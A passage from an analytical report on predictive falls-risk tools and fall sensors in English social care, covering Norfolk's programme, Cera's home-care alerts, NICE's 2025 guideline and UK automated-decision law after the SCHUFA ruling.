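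Norfolk County Council's *Proactive Intervention and Prevention Programme*, the specification for organisations bidding to provide its falls service, only partly settles how people will enter the service. The council and its partners will agree on the referral routes, and they expect each person to have had a full conversation, probably with a local help hub, before being referred. The specification lists self-referral only as a possible later change, along with referrals from hospitals, social care, district councils and voluntary groups.

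General practice offers another way to find people. According to an evidence review from NICE, every practice in England has to use the electronic frailty index or a similar tool to identify patients with moderate or severe frailty. The index counts up to 36 problems, such as symptoms, diseases and disabilities, in a patient's GP record. Practices should offer the frailest patients an annual medicines review and, where clinically appropriate, a falls risk assessment. The index is also an automated score and makes mistakes, but it uses different records from the council's tool, so it should find some people the tool misses. If the practice and the council could lawfully compare their lists, they could start looking for false negatives among patients whom the GP considers frail but the council's tool scores low.

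Self-referral can't replace a tool altogether. In her foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, Fiona Taylor, Barking and Dagenham's chief executive, asks whether a council can prevent debt or homelessness by waiting for people to come forward in a crisis. During the pandemic, she writes, the borough used its data to contact thousands of residents at risk weeks before central government and health bodies shared their own data. Many people don't think of themselves as likely to fall, or don't know that a service exists. Those who come forward may well be more confident and better connected. There is good reason to use both approaches, because they miss different people.

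### A queue that never rejects anyone

Another way to protect people with low scores is to forbid the system to reject anyone on its own. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this rule for humanitarian aid, while allowing software to build a queue for human review. The model ranks households and plans within a fixed budget. A person judges the cases, can veto the result, and can ask why a household is ranked where it is. Nowak has trained the model only on artificial data, so nobody yet knows how well the rule would protect real households.

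The falls programme does not follow this rule, because its threshold leaves most people off the list. To comply, the council in the example would have to put all 10,000 people in the queue, in order of their scores. If its callers could phone 2,000 people a year, they would reach the 1,500th person after nine months, which is as far ahead as the real tool predicts. Anyone further down would get her call after the period her prediction covered. The 8,000th person would wait four years, probably longer, and might never get a call even though no one had rejected her, because new notes produce new scores and people with higher ones would keep joining ahead of her.

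When capacity is fixed, a low enough place in the queue is a rejection. How low depends on how fast the queue moves. In its specification, Norfolk County Council asks for capacity to support about 800 people a year in each of seven areas, or 5,600 in total. The county-wide list has about 12,080 names, more than twice that capacity, but only 156 of the 700 people contacted in the first phase accepted a referral. At that rate the whole list would produce about 2,700 referrals, and even twice that rate would fit within a year's capacity. Places on the service might therefore not run out, though the callers' time might, and some areas could fill up before others. A low place may only mean a delay for people in Norfolk's queue, which excludes anyone who scores below 58%.

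The rule still has some value, because a rejection usually closes a case, whereas someone in a queue can move up when her circumstances change or when the council hires more callers. The rule would protect people better if it set a maximum wait, after which everyone gets at least a letter explaining how to ask for help. The council could also set aside some calls for people chosen at random from the lower part of the queue. If 200 of the 2,000 calls a year were set aside this way, each of the roughly 8,000 people lower in the queue would have about a one in 40 chance of getting one, and the council could use the results to estimate how many people the tool misses. A named manager should decide how far down the queue the callers go, because with a fixed budget that decision determines who gets help.

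### Whether a missed offer is a harm

The prevention programme did not exist before the tool, so a woman the tool misses gets no call, just as she would have got none without it. If harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the tool has not harmed her. On this view, correctly flagging 2,100 people in the example is a gain, and missing the other 900 is a lost opportunity. If the council refused to start until it could reach all 3,000, it would help nobody.

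This argument is right when the tool is compared with doing nothing, but the council had other options. It could have phoned everyone over 80 who had already fallen once, or opened a telephone line. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* asks whether people could have run a prevention programme without the tool, but it has no answer because nobody tried to run one that way. If a simple rule would have picked out a woman whom the tool misses, she doesn't get a call because of the method the council chose.

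Nowak reviews an aid programme in Togo that ranked rural households by mobile-phone data and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's other options at the time, which selected people by where they lived, would have missed 55% to 67%. A fuller assessment of households would have missed about 37%, but it needed a register that Togo didn't have. The council's tool may also make many mistakes and still be better than the available alternatives, but the council can't know that until it compares the tool with a simple rule.

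Someone can also have a complaint without being worse off than before. Once a council spends public money on preventing falls, two residents with the same risk have the same claim to an offer. If one gets a call because a care worker visits her every week and writes notes, and the other gets none because she lives alone and sees nobody, the council has treated the second unfairly. But if the classes and home visits prevent few falls, as the trial evidence suggests is possible, she loses little by missing the call.

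The tool could also leave people worse off. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes a warning from Mongan and Kohli, who write about AI in medicine, that people tend to assume a safety system can at worst fail to add safety. A social worker might take a low score as reassurance and put off a visit. A family might assume that the council would have phoned if anything were wrong. Or the council might pay for the programme by cutting a falls clinic that accepted anyone who asked. The published fieldwork doesn't report any of this happening. The last is the easiest to check, since the council's budget would show which services lost money when the calls began.

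## Falls alerts in home care and care homes

The council's falls tool produced a list that a call centre could work through over several weeks. In home care and care homes, falls software more often sends an alert to someone already looking after the person. Some tools estimate who is likely to fall in the next few days, while others detect that someone has fallen, got out of bed or opened the front door. Whoever gets the alert has to decide whom to interrupt, how quickly to respond, and sometimes whether to stop a person moving about.

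### Cera's home-care tool

Cera is a private company that provides home care, mostly on behalf of the NHS and councils. Its carers use a smartphone app to record how each client is doing. NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* (March 2025) says the records include blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and that family members and health staff can add updates. Carers also log signs such as a poor night's sleep or a change in mood, according to the news site BusinessCloud. Cera's abstract, *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk*, describes a model that predicts falls seven days ahead from health conditions, medicines, lifestyle and the items of a standard falls risk assessment.

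The software alerts staff when the risk looks high. The Independent's *Use of AI software that predicts falls and illnesses* explains that the visiting carer can then check that the client has had enough to drink, that any walking aid is in place, and that the way to the toilet and kitchen is clear. The carer can also visit more often or contact the family. Most of these steps take little effort and are harmless, so a false alarm does little harm. But carers' hours are limited, so extra visits to one client may mean less time with another.

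A client whom Cera's tool does not flag still sees a carer, who may notice that the client is unsteady, so the client is better off than someone left off the council's list. But the tool depends on what that same carer enters. If the carer is in a hurry and doesn't record that the client had a bad night, the score may stay low and reassure the next carer.

NHS England reports as many as 5,000 high-risk alerts a day and more than two million visits a month. That is about one alert for every 13 visits, or one every two days for each of the almost 10,000 care workers who use the software. Care workers could probably handle that many, though NHS England does not say how quickly they must respond.

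### What "97% accuracy" could mean

NHS England says the tool can predict a patient's risk of falling "with 97% accuracy", a figure The Independent attributes to pilots. Neither source gives the period, the number of patients who fell or how accuracy was measured. The figure was 83% in August 2023, according to Digital Health's *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy* (2023), and BusinessCloud reported that it applied to predictions up to a week ahead. The model may have improved since then, or Cera may have changed how it measures accuracy.

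As with Norfolk's 70%, the figure means little without a denominator. Predicting a week ahead adds another problem, because few people fall in any one week. Another Cera abstract, *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures*, puts the weekly chance of a fall at up to 6% for clients in the moderate and high-risk groups. The chance is presumably lower for everyone else. If 3% of all clients fall in a week, a tool that never flags anyone would be right 97% of the time.

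The table shows how much the base rate matters. Its third column assumes 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, which is a generous reading of the claim. The last column uses 83% and 86%, the figures *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* gives for a similar home-care tool, which predicts emergency department visits within 7 to 14 days.

| Clients who fall in the week | Accuracy of flagging nobody | Alerts that are right, at 97% and 97% | Alerts that are right, at 83% and 86% |
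|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 25% | 6% |
| 3% | 97% | 50% | 15% |
| 6% | 94% | 67% | 27% |

Even on the generous reading, half the alerts would be false at a base rate of 3%. That could be acceptable if the response to an alert is to move a rug, but less so if it is an extra visit. The comparison tool's developers published its sensitivity, its specificity and the period it covers, all of which a care manager needs for this calculation.

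Cera's evidence that its tool prevents falls comes from before-and-after comparisons. Ubergizmo's *AI pilot reduces elderly falls aims to cut hospital admissions* (2023) reports that 134 patients in an early pilot had 29 falls in the fortnight before the tool was introduced and 23 afterwards. A difference of six falls could easily be chance. A six-week pilot with 614 patients at ten Cera branches found 20% fewer falls, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the branches introduced new falls-related care tasks and care plan reviews at the same time, and these might account for the whole reduction. Cera could test this by giving every branch the reviews but only a randomly chosen half of the branches the alerts.

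NHS England also credits the tool with preventing as many as 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day. This figure appears to be a forecast, because The Independent reports hopes that the wider roll-out will prevent up to 250,000 falls and 500,000 admissions a year, or about 2,050 a day. With 5,000 alerts a day, two in every five would have to prevent a fall or an admission to reach that total.

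No independent test of the 97% figure seems to have been published. Nursing in Practice's *AI tool that predicts falls to be rolled out nationally* reports that Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the NHS Confederation, a membership body for NHS organisations, welcomed the roll-out but asked for such technology to be "robustly evaluated".

### Sensors in people's own homes

Home sensors on doors, fridges, beds and plugs record activity without a carer having to enter anything, and software looks for changes from the person's routine. For *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), researchers from Oxford and RAND Europe studied three English councils that use the sensors, and gave the councils the pseudonyms Riverbourne, Eastvale and Steelgate. They interviewed 51 staff and other stakeholders, 16 family carers and 3 service users between August 2024 and April 2025. Few service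 users took part, mainly because many lacked the capacity to consent to an interview, so the study is better evidence of what relatives and staff think of the sensors than of what it is like to live with them.

Staff and relatives described several benefits, including less time on the floor after a fall and fewer phone calls just to check that someone was all right. The data could also settle disagreements. In Riverbourne, a care provider asked for more paid hours, saying that a client regularly stayed up until 2am, but the sensors showed the client in bed at 11pm.

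The researchers found little measured evidence of these benefits and could not get the data for an economic analysis. In Eastvale, people with sensors had care packages that cost about £280 a week more than those of similar people without them. The likely reason is that practitioners chose sensors for people with complex needs that the records did not capture. The sensors themselves probably did not cause the difference, since the costs date from the start of the care package.

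An earlier study, *New and emerging technology for adult social care* (Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues, 2023), had less encouraging results. The researchers followed one sensor product at two councils and a care provider, where they interviewed 20 people but could not recruit anyone who received care. The sensors were too unstable to collect reliable data for long enough, and the volume of data overwhelmed staff. During the pandemic the supplier also replaced alerts about behaviour, such as fewer trips to the fridge, with alerts about heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen. Care workers can find out whether someone has had a drink, but they may not be trained to judge whether a fast pulse needs a doctor.

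The technology may have improved since. Participants in the later study generally considered it reliable, as long as someone maintained it and the internet connection did not drop.

### False alarms and night staffing

Care homes have staff in the building all night, so an alarm can bring help within minutes if the staff believe it. In Cornwall, nine care homes joined a pilot and seven completed it in 2024, each with one of four products. Some used ceiling-mounted optical sensors, and others used sound and motion sensors or wearables. Cornwall Council's *Case Study* reports that televisions and radios set off some systems, that creaky floors made others hard to place, and that false alerts and missed detections reduced trust. Staff were more positive, especially about the ceiling-mounted system, where training was good and the supplier was responsive.

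The evaluators compared ambulance records from the pilot homes with those from the rest of Cornwall, using data on 183 homes from April 2021 to December 2024. Falls and call-outs were already decreasing across the county, and the ambulance service had begun handling more incidents by telephone. The pilot homes followed the same trend, so the evaluators concluded that any direct effect was at best modest. Three homes had one fall each during their trial and another had none, but such small numbers could be due to chance.

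A home might still want the sensors because they could save staff time. As an invented example, suppose two staff look after 30 residents during a ten-hour night. Checking every resident every two hours, at two minutes a check, takes five hours of staff time. If the staff rely on sensors instead, and each room produces a false alarm once every five nights, they answer six false alarms a night. At five minutes each, that takes half an hour.

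The sensors save four and a half hours, but if one resident a week falls at night, 42 of every 43 alarms are false. A care worker who has hurried to 42 false alarms may well finish what she is doing before she answers the next. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but miss more falls. It would be sensible to keep one or two rounds, because without any, a resident whose fall the sensor missed could lie on the floor until morning.

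Fewer checks can also benefit residents. Health Innovation Network's *Exploring the use of technology to detect and prevent falls* reports a discussion in which care providers said residents slept better because staff no longer disturbed them. One provider had recorded no night-time falls in 20 months. The participants acknowledged that most of their evidence was anecdotal and wanted independent analysis of suppliers' claims.

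At the same discussion, a provider with about 30 beds estimated that it could save £43,000 a year by reducing one-to-one night shifts, in which a member of staff watches a single resident. This would almost cover the cost of the technology. But someone in the room can steady a resident who is standing up, whereas staff responding to an alarm have to come from elsewhere in the building. If both night staff are needed to lift one resident, nobody can respond to the next alarm until they finish. A manager considering cutting a shift should find out how long residents wait on a bad night, not just the average wait.

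*Artificial Intelligence–Powered Digital Health Platform and Wearable Devices Improve Outcomes*, a study of American assisted living communities, reports that one alert system helped staff acknowledge alerts 40% faster and reach residents in 37% less time. Staff also wore devices, and the system measured their performance, so some of the gain may have come from monitoring them.

### When nobody answers

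In Baum and Laux's terms, the person who gets an alert is a "gate", because nothing happens unless they act. The three councils in the Oxford and RAND study gave this role to different people.

| Council | Who watches for changes in routine | Who handles urgent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Riverbourne | A monitoring team at the council's service partner | The same partner, which contacts relatives |
| Eastvale | Relatives and friends | The technology supplier |
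| Steelgate | The care provider and council for long-term users; relatives and the supplier after a hospital stay | Nobody through the sensors; the council offered a separate emergency kit |

Even Riverbourne, which had set up a team for the purpose, had not settled who was accountable for acting on the data. One staff member said that short-term monitoring needed someone to look at the data consistently, and that this "isn't really in place". The team also relied on relatives to visit or to find a neighbour or paid carer who could. Staff in Eastvale worried that exhausted relatives would stop responding. The supplier in Glasby and colleagues' study said that some customers expected the technology itself to phone an ambulance.

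The absence of an alert can also mislead, because the battery may be flat or someone may have unplugged the hub. Riverbourne's service partner could not check the batteries remotely, so it visited every six months. A system should send an alert when data is missing, and someone has to answer that alert too.

If a daughter misses a message because she is at work, it would be unfair to judge her by the standard of a paid service. She may have agreed to look at an app without agreeing to be on call all night. The council designed the arrangement and should answer for its gaps. It could specify, for each type of alert, who responds, how soon, and who is next if that person doesn't. After a bad outcome, it could then check whether anyone had been assigned to respond and, if so, whether that person had failed to do so.

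### Consent, refusal and the choice to take a risk

The older person decides whether to have sensors at home, if she is able to. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, staff must presume that an adult has capacity unless they can show otherwise, and an unwise choice alone doesn't prove a lack of capacity. Capacity also depends on the decision, so someone who can't manage her money may still be able to refuse a camera. If the older person can't decide about sensors, other people must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive options.

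Many people with sensors have trouble understanding them. In Eastvale, 36% had dementia. Glasby and colleagues point out the irony that the people the technology is most meant to help may find it hardest to consent. One family in Riverbourne told a woman with dementia that the sensors were "alarms for the property". A relative in Steelgate had added cameras and told the woman being filmed about them, but did not think she realised what they could do. The relative said she would be "mortified" if she knew.

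A vague explanation does not amount to consent, even though the relatives may have been right that monitoring was in these women's interests. It would be more honest to record that someone else made the decision, and why. Cameras also allow partial consent. One system that care homes are trying can run in a privacy mode or with a full view, depending on what the resident agrees to.

Some people refuse to have the equipment in their homes. An installer in Eastvale described being told by some people to take it away, and councils withdrew sensors that users found too intrusive. People who receive care told Glasby and colleagues that they worried data would start to determine their care and that they would see less of their care workers. They also asked whether they could choose not to take part. The right to refuse means little if people who refuse get less help, so a council needs to be able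 to offer something else, such as a daily phone call.

Sensors also reveal small risks that older people used to take without anyone knowing. A son in Eastvale saw that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes. When he rang, she said she had wanted to see who was passing, and he told her not to do it again. He thought she was lonely, and a visitor might have done her more good than the warning. For others, the monitoring meant more freedom. A woman in Steelgate said the sensors let her father live alone, although he had rapidly worsening dementia and refused all home care.

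NICE's *Falls* (2025) advises staff to reassure care home residents that they should not avoid getting up and moving around, although its committee recognises that mobile residents are more exposed to the risk of falling. A home that judges its alarms only by the number of falls could count a resident who has stopped walking as a success, so it should also track how much residents move about and go out.

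### NICE's case for assessing people without scoring them

NICE published its falls guideline on 29 April 2025, the month after NHS England announced the Cera roll-out. Its first recommendation, which makes no exception for machine learning, is "Do not use falls risk prediction tools to predict a person's risk of falling." The guideline covers people aged 65 or over, and those aged 50 to 64 with a factor that could raise their risk, in hospitals, residential care and the community. Services do not have to follow the guideline, though NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account.

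The committee found only limited, very low-quality evidence on these tools, and the tools' sensitivity and specificity were below an acceptable level. It concluded that nobody can predict a fall with any accuracy, because falls depend on the surroundings as well as the person. It also thought the tools could be a distraction, since they sort people into high and low risk without recommending what to do next.

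NICE wants staff in the community to ask people whether they have fallen in the last year, instead of using a score. Those who have should get a comprehensive assessment if they are frail, needed treatment for an injury, lost consciousness, could not get up on their own, or fell more than once. Anyone else who has fallen should get a check of gait and balance and, if there is a problem, the offer of an exercise programme. In hospitals and care homes, staff should offer everybody the comprehensive assessment, which covers such things as blood pressure, medicines, eyesight and footwear. Unlike a score, it identifies specific problems that staff can respond to, for example by referring a patient with cataracts to an eye specialist.

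NICE's approach has weaknesses too. Asking about past falls is itself a simple way of predicting future ones, and it misses people who haven't fallen yet or don't admit to having fallen. The committee found no evidence on which assessment methods are most accurate, so its advice relies partly on members' experience. The general practice trial described earlier also gives reason to doubt that fuller assessment prevents fractures.

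Developers of prediction tools argue that scores help to direct limited services, though none seems to have replied to NICE directly. The University of Leeds' *Using NHS data to predict patients’ risk of falling* presents eFalls, which calculates risk from information already in GP records. Its developers tested it on two large datasets from Wales and England and want to use it to find people who would benefit from specialist assessment. In *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection*, Gertner, Dvir and colleagues argue that identifying high-risk residents accurately may help reduce falls. The argument for scores is stronger in general practice, where nobody can assess every older patient, than in a care home that assesses every resident, where a score could only change the order of assessments.

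The two sides may be closer than the recommendation suggests. Elsewhere in the guideline, the committee says that any risk assessment tool should be used alongside a comprehensive assessment, which is roughly what the eFalls developers propose. The recommendation concerns prediction, so it does not rule out sensors that detect a fall. For care homes, NICE found limited evidence of benefit from two kinds of monitoring technology. It called for more research on this, and on how accurately wearable devices identify people at risk.

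NICE's advice is harder to justify for Cera's tool than for a yearly risk score. A carer who already knows that a client fell last spring learns little from a high score for the year, but might do something useful on learning that the client has slept badly and has a temperature this week. The committee's reasons do not cover such short-term changes, and Cera's pilots have not separated the effect of the alerts from that of the care plan reviews. For now, a home-care manager has better grounds for asking every client about recent falls and arranging medicine reviews and home safety checks than for relying on alerts, which could be used in addition.

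## The SCHUFA ruling and UK data law: where the law finds the decision

The falls team argued about which step was the decision because data protection law gives people extra protection against some automated decisions. A German loan dispute raised the same question, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on it in December 2023. The UK had left the EU by then, and Parliament has since rewritten the UK version of the rule. An English council can therefore use the Court's reasoning but has to follow the UK version.

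### A credit score and a refused loan

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to calculate a score, such as the probability that the person will repay a loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerns a woman identified as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her.

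OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. But a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so it couldn't have explained the score to her either.

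In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects her interests, or she has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health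 data, need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Long before the GDPR, a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

Article 22 could be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the score is only preparation and the lender's refusal is the decision. If a loan officer seriously considers the application, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply to anyone. On the wide reading, calculating the score is itself the decision if the lender relies on the score heavily enough.

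### Why the Court chose the wide reading

The Court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because the regulation's introductory text says that a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it could cover a calculated probability. The second condition was easily met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. It held that calculating the score is a decision if the score "plays a determining role" in whether the person gets credit.

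The court's main reason was that the narrow reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The GDPR entitles someone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the lender would owe it to her but not have it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

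The ruling also affects what a human reviewer at the lender can achieve. If the score is the decision, a loan officer who looks at it afterwards cannot make the calculation any less automated. But she can affect whether the score counts as a decision if her own judgment changes enough of the outcomes. If she often lends to people with low scores because of other information she has, the lender no longer draws "strongly" on the score, and the score may stop being a decision.

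The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" is enough, but it is arguable whether refusing 60% of them would be. The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may know little about. Despite these drawbacks, the narrow reading would have left OQ with nobody to ask about the score.

The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters for people who don't know that a system has scored them, such as those a falls tool leaves off its list.

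### Later rulings, a fine and a proposed change

The SCHUFA judgment established who owes an explanation. In a second case, C-203/22, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 on what an organisation has to explain. As Rijo reports, it must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must put the claim to the regulator or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court used the ruling to order a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks.

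The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to a simpler process in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The case followed a complaint by 171 French drivers, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Uber's systems deactivated accounts without human involvement when they flagged suspected fraud or when a driver's customer ratings fell below a threshold. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It also said that it ended these practices in 2021 and 2022 and that its current policies include human review, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The fine concerns the earlier practices, so it doesn't settle whether the current reviews are good enough.

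In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would have made it easier to justify an automated decision under Article 22 as necessary for a contract. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. Negotiators provisionally agreed the package's AI rules in May 2026, and by June these and the GDPR amendments had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Rijo's account, from October 2026, still describes Article 22 with its original exceptions and safeguards.

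### A falls score passed to a call centre

UK courts don't have to follow CJEU judgments made after 2020, but they may take them into account. A court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning to the falls programme, in which software calculates a score and a different organisation acts on it.

The result depends on which outcome the court considers. The programme relies completely on the score to choose whom to phone. Nobody below the threshold gets a call, whereas German banks refused low scorers in "almost all" cases. To choose between an exercise class and a home safety visit, the caller relies on the resident's answers, and the score may hardly matter. The score could therefore be a decision about who gets a call but only background information for what the caller offers. This agrees with Binns and Veale's warning about focusing on the last step.

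SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, each responsible for its own use of the data. In the falls programme, the technology company worked as the council's subcontractor, so the council is probably responsible for both the score and the call. An older woman would then know whom to ask. But the company keeps the workings of its language software secret, so the council might owe her an explanation that it can't give. The council should settle this in the contract before anyone asks.

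A council might also argue that the tool decides nothing because it only applies a threshold that a manager chose. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, addresses a similar argument in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, a system that accepts or rejects payment cards according to a list makes no decision of its own, because a person has already made it. But a lettings platform that assesses people's payment history and behaviour before allowing a let does make a decision, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person.

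The falls programme includes both kinds of step. Removing everyone under 65 applies a rule that a person set. Flagging everyone above 58% depends on the tool's evaluation of each person, even though a person chose the threshold. The ICO also counts any conclusion reached after analysis as a decision if it may influence what someone does next. That is another reason to doubt Norfolk County Council's statement that its algorithm makes no decisions.

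### Whether a missed offer is "similarly significant"

The last condition is the hardest to apply. A low falls score probably has no legal effect. The ICO gives refusing access to a public service as an example of one, but a woman who never applied for falls prevention has not had an application refused.

The effect could still be "similarly significant". The ICO tells organisations to consider how far a decision affects things like someone's health, including access to medical interventions, and access to essential services. It considers a film recommendation unlikely to matter enough. A call about falls lies somewhere in between. The closest example in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) is a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by urgency, which the ICO treats as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. A falls score also ranks people by need, but a patient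 in a low category will normally see a doctor eventually, whereas an unflagged resident may never get a call.

There are good arguments that a missed call is not significant. The resident keeps all the care she already had. If she had been called, she might have declined the offer, as many Norfolk residents did. Even if she had accepted, the service might not have prevented a fracture, judging by the general practice trial. The effect is also less definite for her than for an Uber driver, who loses his income at once when his account closes.

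But a few of the people the tool misses might have avoided a broken hip with a grab rail or a change of medicine. For them the effect would be serious, and the council can't tell in advance who they are. In such cases, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everybody unless the organisation can confidently identify the people whom the decision significantly affects.

A council's own publicity may also count against it. If it announces that its programme greatly reduces fractures, it can't easily argue in court that missing the programme makes no real difference. Good evidence that the programme does little would support that argument, but it would also weaken the council's reason to run the programme.

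Getting an offer is less likely to be significant, because the resident can say no. The call may still worry her, and through it a stranger learns that a program has predicted she will fall, which concerned the team member who worked on privacy. A cautious council should therefore treat the choice of whom to phone as a significant decision. No court seems to have ruled on a preventive offer of this kind.

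### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and the falls team was working under that version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox, a solicitor, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

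Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A falls score is a clear example. As before, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

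The Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. For the police, a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse. The general rule doesn't include the word "adverse", which suggests that a favourable decision can also be significant under that rule. For the intelligence services, a decision falls outside the rules if the process includes an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence it. A supervisor who could have intervened but never did might be enough to meet this test. Councils and companies face a stricter test, which requires a person to actually take part.

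Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes significant decisions by solely automated means must have safeguards that give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that the organisation has to explain the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it, and that a general privacy notice isn't enough. The organisation also has to respond to a challenge within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

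These safeguards suit a loan applicant, who knows that the bank has refused her. They are odd for people whom a falls tool does not flag, because the council would have to contact the people it has chosen not to phone. In the earlier invented example, it would write to 6,500 people to tell them that a program had given them a low score, why it had done so, and how to object.

This might still be a good idea. If one in 20 of them asked for a review, staff would read 325 sets of notes, which would take about 81 hours at 15 minutes each. Reading everybody's notes would take 2,500 hours. The letter could also include advice on preventing falls and a number to call, which would give the programme the self-referral route it lacked. But some people won't understand the letter or feel able to respond. The ICO warns that people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision, and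 that would apply to many older people with dementia.

### The stricter rule for health data

For most data, the 2025 Act lets organisations automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards. Article 22B keeps a prohibition on automating those based "entirely or partly" on special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health. Social care case notes contain a lot of health data. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says that even a small amount of special category data triggers the rule, and that even an uncertain inference about someone's health can count. A falls tool would therefore probably come under the stricter rule even if someone removed every diagnosis from the notes.

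There are three ways to satisfy this requirement. The first is explicit consent, which must cover all the personal data behind the decision. A council could ask its service users for consent, but some lack the capacity to give it, and those who don't reply would be left out of the programme. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, which is rarely the case when a public service contacts people who haven't approached it. The third is that the law requires or authorises the decision. The second and third also need a substantial public interest.

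A council would most likely rely on legal authority. The Care Act 2014 requires English councils to provide or arrange services that help prevent or delay people's need for care. The Act doesn't mention algorithms, but the ICO says it doesn't have to. An organisation with a statutory or common law power may be able to treat an automated decision as authorised if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve its purpose.

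This reading gives public bodies a lot of room to automate, since nearly everything a council does rests on some statutory power. Much then depends on whether automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use that power. A council would find that question much harder to answer without evidence comparing its tool with a simple rule. The comparison would show whether the tool is worth having and help to show whether it is lawful.

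Article 22B prohibits only solely automated decisions, so it would not apply to the programme if a person made a meaningful decision. The council therefore has a strong legal incentive to say that a person decides.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

According to the ICO's draft guidance, a person is meaningfully involved if she reviews the decision while she can still change the outcome. She needs the authority and discretion to change it, enough training to understand how the system works and where it goes wrong, and the relevant data about the person the decision affects. She should review every decision this way, and the organisation should keep a record of how she was involved.

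Under the guidance, designing or building the system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before the system makes a decision about anyone. Typing in the data does not count either. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain solely automated.

The table applies these conditions to people in or around the falls programme. The judgments in the last column are interpretations, since the ICO's examples don't include a falls tool.

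| Person | What she does | Is she meaningfully involved in choosing whom to phone? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the threshold in advance | No, because she considers no individual case |
| Administrator | Removes people who have died or live in care homes | Hardly, because she checks eligibility and sees only flagged people |
| Caller | Phones the people on the list and chooses a service | No, though she probably is in choosing the service |
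| Auditor | Reads the notes of 300 unflagged people | At most for those 300, if she can add them to the list |
| Complaints reviewer | Reconsiders a case when someone objects | No, because she acts after the decision |

The complaints reviewer provides what the law calls human intervention, one of the four safeguards. The ICO distinguishes this from human involvement, which comes before the decision takes effect and determines whether the safeguards are needed. An organisation whose only human review is a complaints process therefore still makes solely automated decisions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly distinguishes between review that keeps a decision from being solely automated and review as a compliance task.

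Sampling unflagged people and lowering the threshold are two of the most useful things a council can do about people the system misses, but neither satisfies the legal test, because neither makes an individual decision any less automated. The test is still reasonable for its purpose of establishing whether a person considered the particular case. A council should not assume that passing the test makes the system accurate, or stop sampling because sampling does not satisfy it.

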